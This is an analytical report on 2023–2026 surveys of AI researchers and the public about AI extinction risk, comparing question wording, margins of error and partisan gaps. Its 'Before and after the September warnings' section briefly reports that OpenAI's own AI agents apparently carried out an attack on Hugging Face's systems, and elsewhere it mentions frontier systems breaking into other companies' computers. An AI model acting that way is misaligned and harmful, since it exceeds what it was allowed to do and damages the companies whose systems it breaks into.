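In June 2026, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published another expert study whose headline result sounds far more alarming than ESPAI's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, assuming business as usual, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. With pragmatic measures to reduce the dangers, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

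The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. IDM also includes civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, and the death toll in the LEAP question is more than 800 times the million-death threshold. Someone could expect several of these catastrophes by 2030 and still consider extinction far-fetched. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the five most persistent risks, which suggests that many of the experts were thinking of losses on the scale of these thresholds.

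The team also used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. The panel did this over three rounds in late 2025. The process can improve forecasts by correcting errors and showing people facts they had missed. But the results describe what a group thought after several exchanges about AI risks, while ESPAI records what researchers answer on their own in about 15 minutes. The panel, drawn from 37 countries, also included policy advisers and governance specialists.

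### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. He took this to suggest that unease about the pace was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

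The figures match a survey that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October and released at the end of the month. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says that 103 people took part online, and that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Of the participants, 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America.

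When asked about the pace of frontier development, 39.2% of respondents wanted it slower, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep it as it was. The first two groups total 54.9%, and the percentages imply that they were 56 of 102 respondents. If six of those 56 had chosen another answer, the headline figure would have been just under half. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would be almost 10 points, and Playtech does not report how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them.

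The timing could also have affected who took part. Cybernews began interviewing a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Researchers with strong feelings about the subject may have been especially keen to answer that week, and in a sample of 103, only a few of them would be enough to shift the results by several points.

Sandle's "no longer" implies a change, but in 2022 about half of the ESPAI respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and few of them can have been campaigners. A month earlier than Sandle, Portfolio had concluded from the fourth ESPAI wave that this fear among researchers is nothing new.

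Some of the Cybernews questions resemble older ones, so it is worth setting them side by side:

| Cybernews, October 2026 | Closest earlier result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century | 41% on ESPAI's version with a 100-year limit, 2023 | A "catastrophe" may be milder than extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| 55% wanted frontier development slowed or paused | 34% chose a slower pace in ESPAI, December 2024 | ESPAI asks which global pace would make people most optimistic |
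| 9.7% expected an extremely negative long-term impact | 12% of the US public, 2018 | Different population, and the 2018 question assumed high-level machine intelligence |

None of these pairs is an exact repeat. The first comes closest, and it shows no rise. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a figure about the same as the one from three years earlier, although the later question seems to count more outcomes. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower, so the match is only weak evidence that concern was stable. But it doesn't suggest that researchers had become more frightened by the autumn of 2026.

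The 21-point rise in the second pair may come partly from how the questions were worded. A person can think development should slow down because companies are behaving recklessly and still be most optimistic about a future in which AI advances quickly and safely. The Cybernews question is also about frontier systems, which had been in the news for breaking into other companies' computers, while the ESPAI question is about AI progress in general. Pollsters would need to ask the same people both questions to learn how much of the gap comes from the wording.

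Wanting a slowdown is also a poor indicator of fearing extinction. When Cybernews asked for the greatest AI risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. Only 20.4% chose misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their designers did not intend. Even if all of them favoured slowing or pausing, most supporters would still have ranked another risk first.

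Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that AI systems that improve themselves with little human involvement would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy opens its article with the combined figure, nearly two-thirds. As with the 2022 survey of language researchers, people can call something plausible while giving it a small probability, and a "major risk" may never materialise. In the same sample, 48.5% expected AI's long-term impact to be fairly or very good, and 29.1% expected it to be somewhat or extremely negative.

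A still smaller survey used wording much closer to ESPAI's. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg, who put the risk between 60% and 80%. In a sample of 50, three answers of 70% would add more than four points to the mean, over twice the rise that Grace's team found among all its respondents between 2023 and 2024.

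Other respondents told the newspaper that the risk was low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe was very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A researcher who holds this view has no obvious way to say so in ESPAI, and must either type a number or leave the question blank. In December 2024, 1,489 of the 1,580 people in the analysis typed a number.

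## Public polls from 2025 to late 2026

Between 2023 and September 2026, worry that AI would end humanity grew among liberals in the United States but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

YouGov first asked the question behind these figures in April 2023. It asks how concerned people are, "if at all", about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The April 2026 answer options were very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, and not sure. The question's wording differed from the original only in spelling out "artificial intelligence (AI)". This consistent wording makes YouGov's the most useful public series on extinction, since Monmouth's two readings are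 from 2015 and January 2023 and Pew's series measures general unease.

### Nearly the same national figure in 2023 and 2026

| YouGov survey | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

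The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. The last figure comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026), in which 18% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned.

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the April 2026 survey after weighting, about 1.3 times the margin for a simple random sample of that size. If the same factor applies to the other surveys of about 1,000 people, the margin of error for a change between two of them is a little over five points. The ten-point fall after April 2023 and the nine-point rise after late 2024 are therefore too large to be explained by chance, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 could be.

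The trend depends on where the comparison starts. YouGov correctly reported in mid-2025 that concern had risen from 37% to 43% in three months, but concern was still slightly lower than two years earlier.

The April 2023 readings may have been unusually high. YouGov took them within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause, when the danger was widely covered in the news. Question order could also have raised them, because the first poll asked about concern after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov tested this in the second poll by moving that question later and asking about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also didn't ask the 10% who said AI could not possibly end humanity how concerned they were. The result was the same, so order seems to have mattered little in 2023.

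That test doesn't cover the later surveys, which were long questionnaires about AI. In April 2026, the extinction question was the thirtieth of those YouGov published. Respondents had already compared AI with professionals at tasks such as performing surgery and writing stand-up comedy, and had just said whether they would trust it with decisions about deadly force. It is hard to guess whether these earlier questions made extinction seem more or less plausible. Comparisons among the surveys since 2024 are probably more reliable than comparisons with 2023, and they suggest a rise, mostly in the first half of 2025.

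Other concerns about AI rose at about the same time. The share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependency on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points, almost as much as concern about extinction. Since such different concerns rose together, people had probably become more pessimistic about AI in general rather than heard a new argument about extinction.

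The June 2025 result probably doesn't come from a sample that happened to contain gloomier people, because the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

The similar totals for 2023 and 2026 also conceal a large change by age:

| Age | Concerned, 7 to 11 April 2023 | Concerned, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 43% |
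| 65 and over | 30% | 44% |
| All adults | 46% | 45% |

In 2023 the youngest adults were twice as likely to be concerned as the oldest, but by 2026 there was no difference. Concern fell 17 points among the youngest and rose 14 points among the oldest. With 200 to 300 people in each group, the margin on these changes is about 12 points, so both are probably real, though neither is measured precisely. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes young adults' general concern about AI as still rising, with jobs a major worry.

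### What a rise among liberals does to the total

The figures for liberals and conservatives don't determine the national total, which also depends on moderates and on people who don't place themselves anywhere. Suppose that liberals are 30% of adults, conservatives 35% and everyone else 35%. If the 2023 figures by ideology belong with the national 46%, about 50% of everyone else must have been concerned that year. The total for September 2026 then depends on what happened in that third group:

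| Concerned among everyone else, September 2026 | National total |
|---|---|
| 40% | 48% |
| 50% (no change) | 51% |
| 60% | 55% |

In the middle row, the national figure has risen by about five points since 2023. Liberals contribute 5.7 points (0.30 × 19), and conservatives subtract 0.35 (0.35 × −1). It would be accurate to report that Americans as a whole had become more afraid of extinction, but 70% of them would belong to groups in which concern had not risen.

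The camp would still have grown, but this kind of growth is limited. If every remaining liberal became concerned, the national total would rise by only about 12 more points (0.30 × 39). Any further growth would have to come from people whose views, in this example, had not changed in three years.

The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. If YouGov interviewed 300 liberals each time, the margin of error on the change would be about ten points after weighting. The one-point fall among conservatives could easily be noise.

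The group itself may also have changed, because people can start or stop calling themselves liberal. Out of 100 adults in 2023, 30 would be liberals, and 42% of those, or 12.6 people, would be concerned. If ten worried moderates then began calling themselves liberal, 22.6 of 40 liberals would be concerned. The liberal figure would rise from 42% to about 57% without anyone changing their mind about AI. However, this would require a tenth of the population to adopt a new political label, all of them worried about AI. A smaller shift could explain a few points of the rise but not most of it.

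It isn't clear when liberals and conservatives diverged. In April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, but fewer Democrats said they weren't sure (12% against 17%). Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were 59% and 58%, so there was almost no partisan gap. The margin of error on the difference between the parties is about ten points, and party is not the same as ideology, so a moderate gap between liberals and conservatives could already have existed, though a 17-point gap would be harder to reconcile with these figures.

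YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 people between 18 February and 1 March about the possibility of "a technology", rather than AI specifically, ending the human race. Overall, 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. That is lower than the 45% for AI a month later, although AI is a technology and the broader question should logically have produced the higher figure. The difference is within the margin of error, but YouGov had found something similar in 2023, when 43% were concerned about humanity ending for any reason and 46% about AI ending it. As with the ESPAI question about loss of control, naming a specific cause may make the danger easier to imagine.

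Politics could explain why concern rose only among liberals. By autumn 2026 President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and 92% of Democrats disapproved of how he was handling AI. Some liberals may have started to take the danger seriously because a president they distrust dismissed it, or may have used the survey question to express their opposition to him. If conservatives had followed Trump's lead, their concern should have fallen, but it didn't change. Politicians and activists didn't divide neatly along political lines either. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a mid-September forum on AI in Washington that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both headlined.

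### Three polls in September 2026

Within about two weeks of one another, three other national polls asked about AI harming or destroying people. In a poll that the London research firm Public First ran for the news site Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll with YouGov, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure, with 73% concerned about a threat to human survival.

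The table adds YouGov's April reading and an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which The Pulse of NH also reports:

| Poll, 2026 | Dates | Adults interviewed | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 | AI will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
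| CBS News | 16 to 18 September | 2,051 | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worried | Most |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | National sample | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |

The questions differ enough to explain these results without any change in opinion. If the results were a trend, fear of extinction would have risen by 28 points in six months and then fallen by 40 points within a few weeks, and public opinion on a subject like this does not swing that sharply.

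As in the 2023 polls, milder wording probably explains some of the difference. Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race.

Politico asked people to rate the risk, and its answer options encouraged them to choose the middle. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* lists the remaining answers: 15% thought the risk extremely small, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know. There was apparently no option between "moderate" and "extremely small", so people who considered the risk low but not negligible had no obvious answer, and choosing "moderate" would have placed them in the 63%. "Moderate" was the most popular answer, at 26%.

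News coverage then made the result sound stronger. Politico's own summary, as quoted by Common Dreams, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". The Common Dreams headline said that 63% fear this, though people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily afraid.

The treatment of undecided people accounts for the whole gap between Politico and Quinnipiac, at least arithmetically. At Politico 15% didn't know, while Quinnipiac's four answers add up to 98%, leaving only 2% without an opinion. Excluding the undecided from both polls gives

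Politico: 63 / 85 = 74%

Quinnipiac: 73 / 98 = 74%

The match is partly luck, because the questions still differ. The same adjustment raises YouGov's April figure only to 54% (45 / 83), so undecided respondents don't account for the difference between YouGov and the other two.

The percentages giving the stronger answers in the autumn polls are also fairly close. In the Quinnipiac poll 38% were very concerned, in the Politico poll 37% considered the risk significant or destruction almost certain, and in the October poll 33% saw a high risk of extinction. This suggests that around a third of Americans took the danger very seriously that autumn. The milder answers are much more sensitive to wording, because they include everyone who isn't sure how worried to be.

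CBS News asked about AI harming people, which, as in the AIMS survey, covers much more than extinction. Even more people in the CBS poll worried about humans using AI to harm others. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. At least some of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than of AI beyond human control.

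### How politics divided the answers

Politico's results show a much smaller political gap than YouGov's. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), which presents the result as a fear that both sides share, breaks the answers down further:

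| Politico, September 2026 | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| Almost certain or significant | 43% | 34% | 9 points |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

The bottom row adds up the rounded figures in The Blaze, so it differs slightly from The Express Tribune's 70% and 60%. The same share of each group chose the top of the scale, and the groups differ mainly in how many people see a "significant" risk. The political gap is therefore zero if you compare only the top answer and about ten points if you compare the totals.

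One reason for YouGov's wider gap of 17 points may be that it compared liberals with conservatives. Many Harris voters are moderates, and so are some Trump voters, so comparing the two electorates mixes people from the middle into both sides. Imagine that 60% of Harris voters are liberals and 75% of Trump voters are conservatives, with concern at YouGov's levels of 61% and 44%, and that half of all the other voters are concerned:

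Harris voters: 0.60 × 61 + 0.40 × 50 = 57%

Trump voters: 0.75 × 44 + 0.25 × 50 = 46%

The gap shrinks from 17 points to 11 even though nobody changes their answer. The proportions are invented but plausible, and they bring YouGov's result into line with Politico's.

Grouping cannot be the whole explanation, because two other autumn polls found wide gaps between the parties. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey for the Economist from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That question covers every kind of risk, including job losses and inequality, which also divide the parties. The October poll found a 30-point gap on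 inequality (66% against 36%), so a question about AI risks in general is likely to show a larger gap than one about extinction alone.

Question wording probably matters as well, but the difference between asking about concern and asking about risk doesn't explain the results well. Asking whether people are *concerned* prompts them to express an attitude towards AI, while asking how large a risk is sounds more like a factual question. This would make YouGov's question more sensitive to politics than Politico's. But the October poll also asked people to rate a risk, and its 16-point gap is close to YouGov's.

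The source of respondents is a less likely explanation. YouGov's respondents showed a wide gap on one question, but YouGov also supplied the respondents for the CBS News poll at about the same time, and CBS News concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". That conclusion is about attitudes to AI in general, however, and may not exactly describe the answers on autonomous harm.

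Chance could account for all of the seven-point difference between YouGov's gap and Politico's. If YouGov's September sample had 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error on the gap between them is about ten points after weighting. With 700 voters on each side, Politico's gap has a margin of about five points before any allowance for weighting. The margin on the difference between the two gaps is then √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Both polls are compatible with the same underlying divide, somewhere between ten and seventeen points.

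The change within YouGov's series is harder to dismiss as sampling error. Liberals went from three points below conservatives to 17 points above them, a shift of 20 points. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error on that shift would be about 14 points.

### Before and after the September warnings

Several alarming stories about AI broke between YouGov's April survey and the autumn polls. In July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and OpenAI then found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay calling for slower development. Politico's pollsters began interviewing the next day, and CBS News's pollsters began on 16 September.

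Given these dates, the warnings may explain the high figures, but testing this would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the warnings. YouGov's comparison by ideology doesn't do this, because its earlier figures are from 2023. Liberals could have become more worried at any time in those three years, and the party figures from April 2026 suggest only that much of the divergence came later.

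Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the last poll before the summer, which used yet another question. In late May and early June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In October, 33% of adults saw a high risk of extinction. The six-point difference does not show that concern rose, because the polls covered different populations and a risk can be high without making the outcome likely. Most people would consider a 20% chance of extinction enormous, but someone who believed in it would presumably have said in June that extinction was not likely.

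The June figure of 27% is below the 44% of Americans who told YouGov in April 2023 that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The drop probably reflects differences in the answer options more than any loss of fear, since YouGov's own question on concern gave almost the same result in spring 2023 and spring 2026.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since its March poll, so six months of news about rogue agents and resignations apparently did not make people much more negative about AI's effect on their own lives. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since it moved separately from such answers in Monmouth's polls.

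Quinnipiac published its 73% without an earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show a trend. The organisation had polled Americans about AI in May 2023, April 2025 and March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release, gives most prominence to jobs, trust and daily life. The share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Like YouGov's series on extinction, this one dipped and then rose, which again suggests that both partly reflect a general mood.

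YouGov described concern as rising that month in both the United States and Britain. The Economist survey appeared under a headline about concerns "rising quickly", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its question to that week's warnings. These reports make a short-term effect more plausible, but they cover AI's risks and impact in general. A person can become more worried about AI after reading about a cyberattack without coming to believe that humanity will die out.

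Alarming news can also affect who responds to a poll. If worried people became 1.2 times as likely as others to complete a survey in the days after Amodei's essay, then under the rule for unequal response, Politico's 63% would correspond to a true figure of about 59%.

It is uncertain whether concern stayed at its September level, because no pollster appears to have repeated any of that month's questions in October or early November. The closest comparison is between Politico's poll, where 37% chose a significant risk or near-certain destruction, and the October poll, where 33% chose a high risk of extinction. The gap is slightly larger than the sampling margin of about three points, but the different wording could easily explain it. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* indicates that the October shares combine "high" and "very high" answers, and nobody knows how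 many of the people who chose "significant" in Politico's poll would have used either word.

Ipsos, which ran the October poll, recruits its panel by random selection, whereas the earlier polls used YouGov's opt-in panel. The finding that a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction is therefore unlikely to come from an unusually anxious group of volunteers. Strong concern was still common a month after the warnings. To learn how much of it the warnings had caused and how much already existed in the spring, Ipsos or YouGov would have to ask the same question again once the warnings were no longer in the news.

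## How survey answers translate into camps and priorities

Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2,704 researchers who answered the overall-impact question in 2023 gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. VentureBeat quotes them as saying that one participant in ten put at least a 25% chance on "outcomes in the range of human extinction". The worried camp in this sample therefore had about 1,570, 1,030 or 270 members, depending on whether the cut-off is 5%, 10% or 25%.

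No single cut-off is correct, because a researcher who enters 5% may find that chance terrifying or may mean that things will almost certainly be fine. Analysts can reasonably choose any cut-off as long as they keep to it. Publishing several helps readers see whether a change at one level also happened at the others.

They also have to keep to one question. The table sets the overall-impact question beside the direct extinction question, with the three versions of the latter combined:

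| Probability given | Overall impact, 2023 | Direct question, 2023 | Direct question, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 58% | More than half | More than half |
| 10% or more | 38% | 47% | 51% |
| 25% or more | About 10% | – | 26% |

The one-in-ten figure almost certainly comes from the overall-impact question, because it seems too low to fit the direct question, where the mean answer in 2023 was 16.6%. Suppose answers below 10% averaged 3%, and answers from 10% up to 25% averaged 15%. If only a tenth of respondents had given 25% or more, that tenth would have had to average about 95% to bring the mean that high.

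Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents answered 25% or more on the direct question in December 2024. Most of the increase from one in ten in 2023 probably comes from the change of question, since the share answering 10% or more rose by only four points. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that the most worried group more than doubled in fourteen months.

### Optimists who fear the worst

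A camp made up of everyone above a cut-off will include many optimists, who think HLMI is more likely to turn out well than badly. The published figures for 2023 are enough to sort the whole sample into four groups:

| Share of all respondents, 2023 | Optimists | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% on "extremely bad" | 33% | 25% | 58% |
| Less than 5% on "extremely bad" | 35% | 7% | 42% |
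| Total | 68% | 32% | 100% |

Only 60% of the researchers sampled fit into two opposing camps, optimists who see less than a 1 in 20 chance of disaster and non-optimists who see at least that much. Most of the other 40% are optimists who also see at least a 1 in 20 chance. Optimists and non-optimists do differ somewhat, since about four-fifths of non-optimists see that much risk, compared with about half of optimists.

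Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. AI Impacts concludes that few respondents are confident optimists or pessimists, and that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together.

Most researchers in the 2023 survey were somewhere between the extremes on AI risk, though public debate can easily give a different impression. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the disagreement with two well-known computer scientists at those extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts P(doom), slang for the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI, at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

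Another question from the 2023 survey would divide respondents differently again. Grace's team asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", slightly fewer than the 59% in 2022. These respondents aren't necessarily sceptics, because a researcher can think that most people worry about the wrong things, such as robots that come to hate us, and still think that AI could end in catastrophe. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, at least 13% must have held both views if the 671 resembled the rest of the sample.

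### Support for safety research

A person's estimate of extinction risk doesn't show what they want done about it. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may want AI companies shut down, while someone who sees a 30% chance may think the benefits justify the gamble. Policy views may therefore be a better guide to which camp someone belongs to. Every wave of ESPAI has included one such question, on how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

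| Wave | Answers | Want more or much more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | – | 72% |

The figures up to 2023 are from Grace and colleagues (an earlier summary gave 69% for 2022), and the last is from Portfolio.

The definition of "AI safety research" hardly changed between surveys, so a broader definition probably doesn't explain this rise. The definition covers research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than at improving their capabilities, and it excludes any reduction in risk that better capabilities would bring anyway. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 read four examples of such research. In 2023, half the respondents also read one about bias in AI systems, which made no difference to the results. Since ESPAI's questions hardly change between waves, the 2024 definition was probably the same or very close.

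*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which presents another part of Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, reports that 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. This figure isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's, because Zhang's team described AI safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Researchers with no interest in catastrophes could easily support that, since those qualities also make a better product. Adding the figure to the series would imply that the entire increase up to 2022 had happened by 2019, but it can't show when support for safety research in ESPAI's narrower sense began to rise.

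The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. This increase is too large to be due to chance, and a change in who responded is unlikely to explain it. The odds of a respondent wanting more research rose from 49/51 to 68/32, a factor of 2.2. If opinion had not changed, supporters would have had to become 2.2 times as likely to answer the survey, relative to everyone else. A factor of 1.19 would have been enough to explain the rise on the direct extinction question between 2023 and 2024.

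By this measure, the camp grew mainly before ChatGPT. Support has risen by four points since 2022, which is within the margin of error.

People can want more safety research without fearing extinction. In December 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more of it and 49% put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10%, so at least 21% did both. Their reasons for wanting more research could include concerns about misinformation, cyberattacks or unreliable software.

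Researchers can also ask for more research without giving anything up. They were less enthusiastic when Grace's team asked them to compare it with other work. In 2023, 54% of respondents considered Stuart Russell's problem at least very important, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

### The preferred pace of progress

Slowing AI down would have more obvious costs. Grace's team repeated its 2023 question about the pace of progress that would make respondents most optimistic:

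| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | About 38% | 34% |

The share who preferred a slower pace hardly changed, at 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, but within that group the share who wanted progress to be *much* slower nearly doubled. Even if only a quarter of respondents received the question in each wave, the margin of error on this four-point rise would be about 3.3 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. People who favoured a slowdown apparently came to want a more drastic one. Giving only the total would hide this change, while saying only that "support for much slower AI has almost doubled" would make the whole group seem to be growing.

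The share who preferred faster progress fell by about four points, which could be due to chance, depending on how many people answered. The published shares for 2024 also add up to only 97%, so a difference of a point or two means little.

The question is a poor guide to policy because respondents had to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors or rival countries would take the lead. A researcher could answer "much slower" and still oppose any slowdown that a single government or company could bring about. Respondents to the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 were asked about something closer to an actual policy, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

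Many researchers who see a serious danger don't want to slow down. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 34% preferred a slower pace, so at least one in six saw that much danger and didn't choose a slower pace. Some may think AI will help prevent other disasters, or that slower progress wouldn't make AI safer.

Among the American public, support for a pause was also more common than fear of extinction. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 supplement, 69% supported a pause and 48% thought extinction likely, so at least about a fifth of respondents wanted a pause without thinking extinction likely. This result and those of Rethink Priorities and YouGov all come from a few months of 2023, so they can't show whether support for a pause has grown.

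### What researchers name without prompting

ESPAI shows how many researchers express concern about AI extinction when a questionnaire raises the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, in a survey published in 2025. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern.

O'Donovan's 3% seems hard to reconcile with the 51% of ESPAI respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even among the 26% who gave it at least a 25% chance, nearly nine in ten would have named something else as their main concern, if the two samples held similar views and all of O'Donovan's 3% came from this group.

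In AI Impacts' FAQ on the ESPAI methodology, Grace argues that O'Donovan's survey was weaker than her own in most relevant ways. Only 4% of those contacted responded, and the team doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. It also did not explain clearly how it chose whom to invite, and it apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Grace has an obvious interest in the comparison, but her criticisms are reasonable.

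Nonresponse bias probably doesn't explain the low figure. If researchers who would name existential risk were only a third as likely as others to respond, the true odds would be three times the observed odds of 3/97. That gives a true share of about 8.5%, still far below ESPAI's figure.

The difference between the questions explains much more. Each researcher has only one primary concern, so someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction but is certain that AI will spread misinformation could sensibly name misinformation. Portfolio similarly argues that a person can take an extreme risk seriously while other problems come first in everyday life. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan's team classified the answers. A researcher who wrote "losing control of AI" or "autonomous weapons" may or may not have been thinking of extinction.

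ESPAI's own list of worries gives an intermediate result. It presents eleven scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
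| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| Two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals | Above 30% each | 46% and 43% |

The scenarios closest to the usual arguments about extinction ranked well below misinformation, but nearly half of respondents thought they deserved serious concern. That is about fifteen times the share in O'Donovan's open question. Some of the difference is because respondents rated each scenario separately, without having to choose between them.

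Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may cause concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Deepfakes already exist, so they score highly on likelihood. Someone who rated misinformation an "extreme" concern and a misaligned AI a "substantial" one could still think the AI would do far more damage.

Rating risks and choosing between them can give different results within a single study. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks one by one and agreed that many were serious. Under business as usual, they gave the largest chance of catastrophic harm, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in deception or weapons design. They agreed less about which risks should come first. When they had to pick their top three, weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, only about twice the 12.5% each risk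 would have received if every expert had picked at random. The other choices were widely dispersed.

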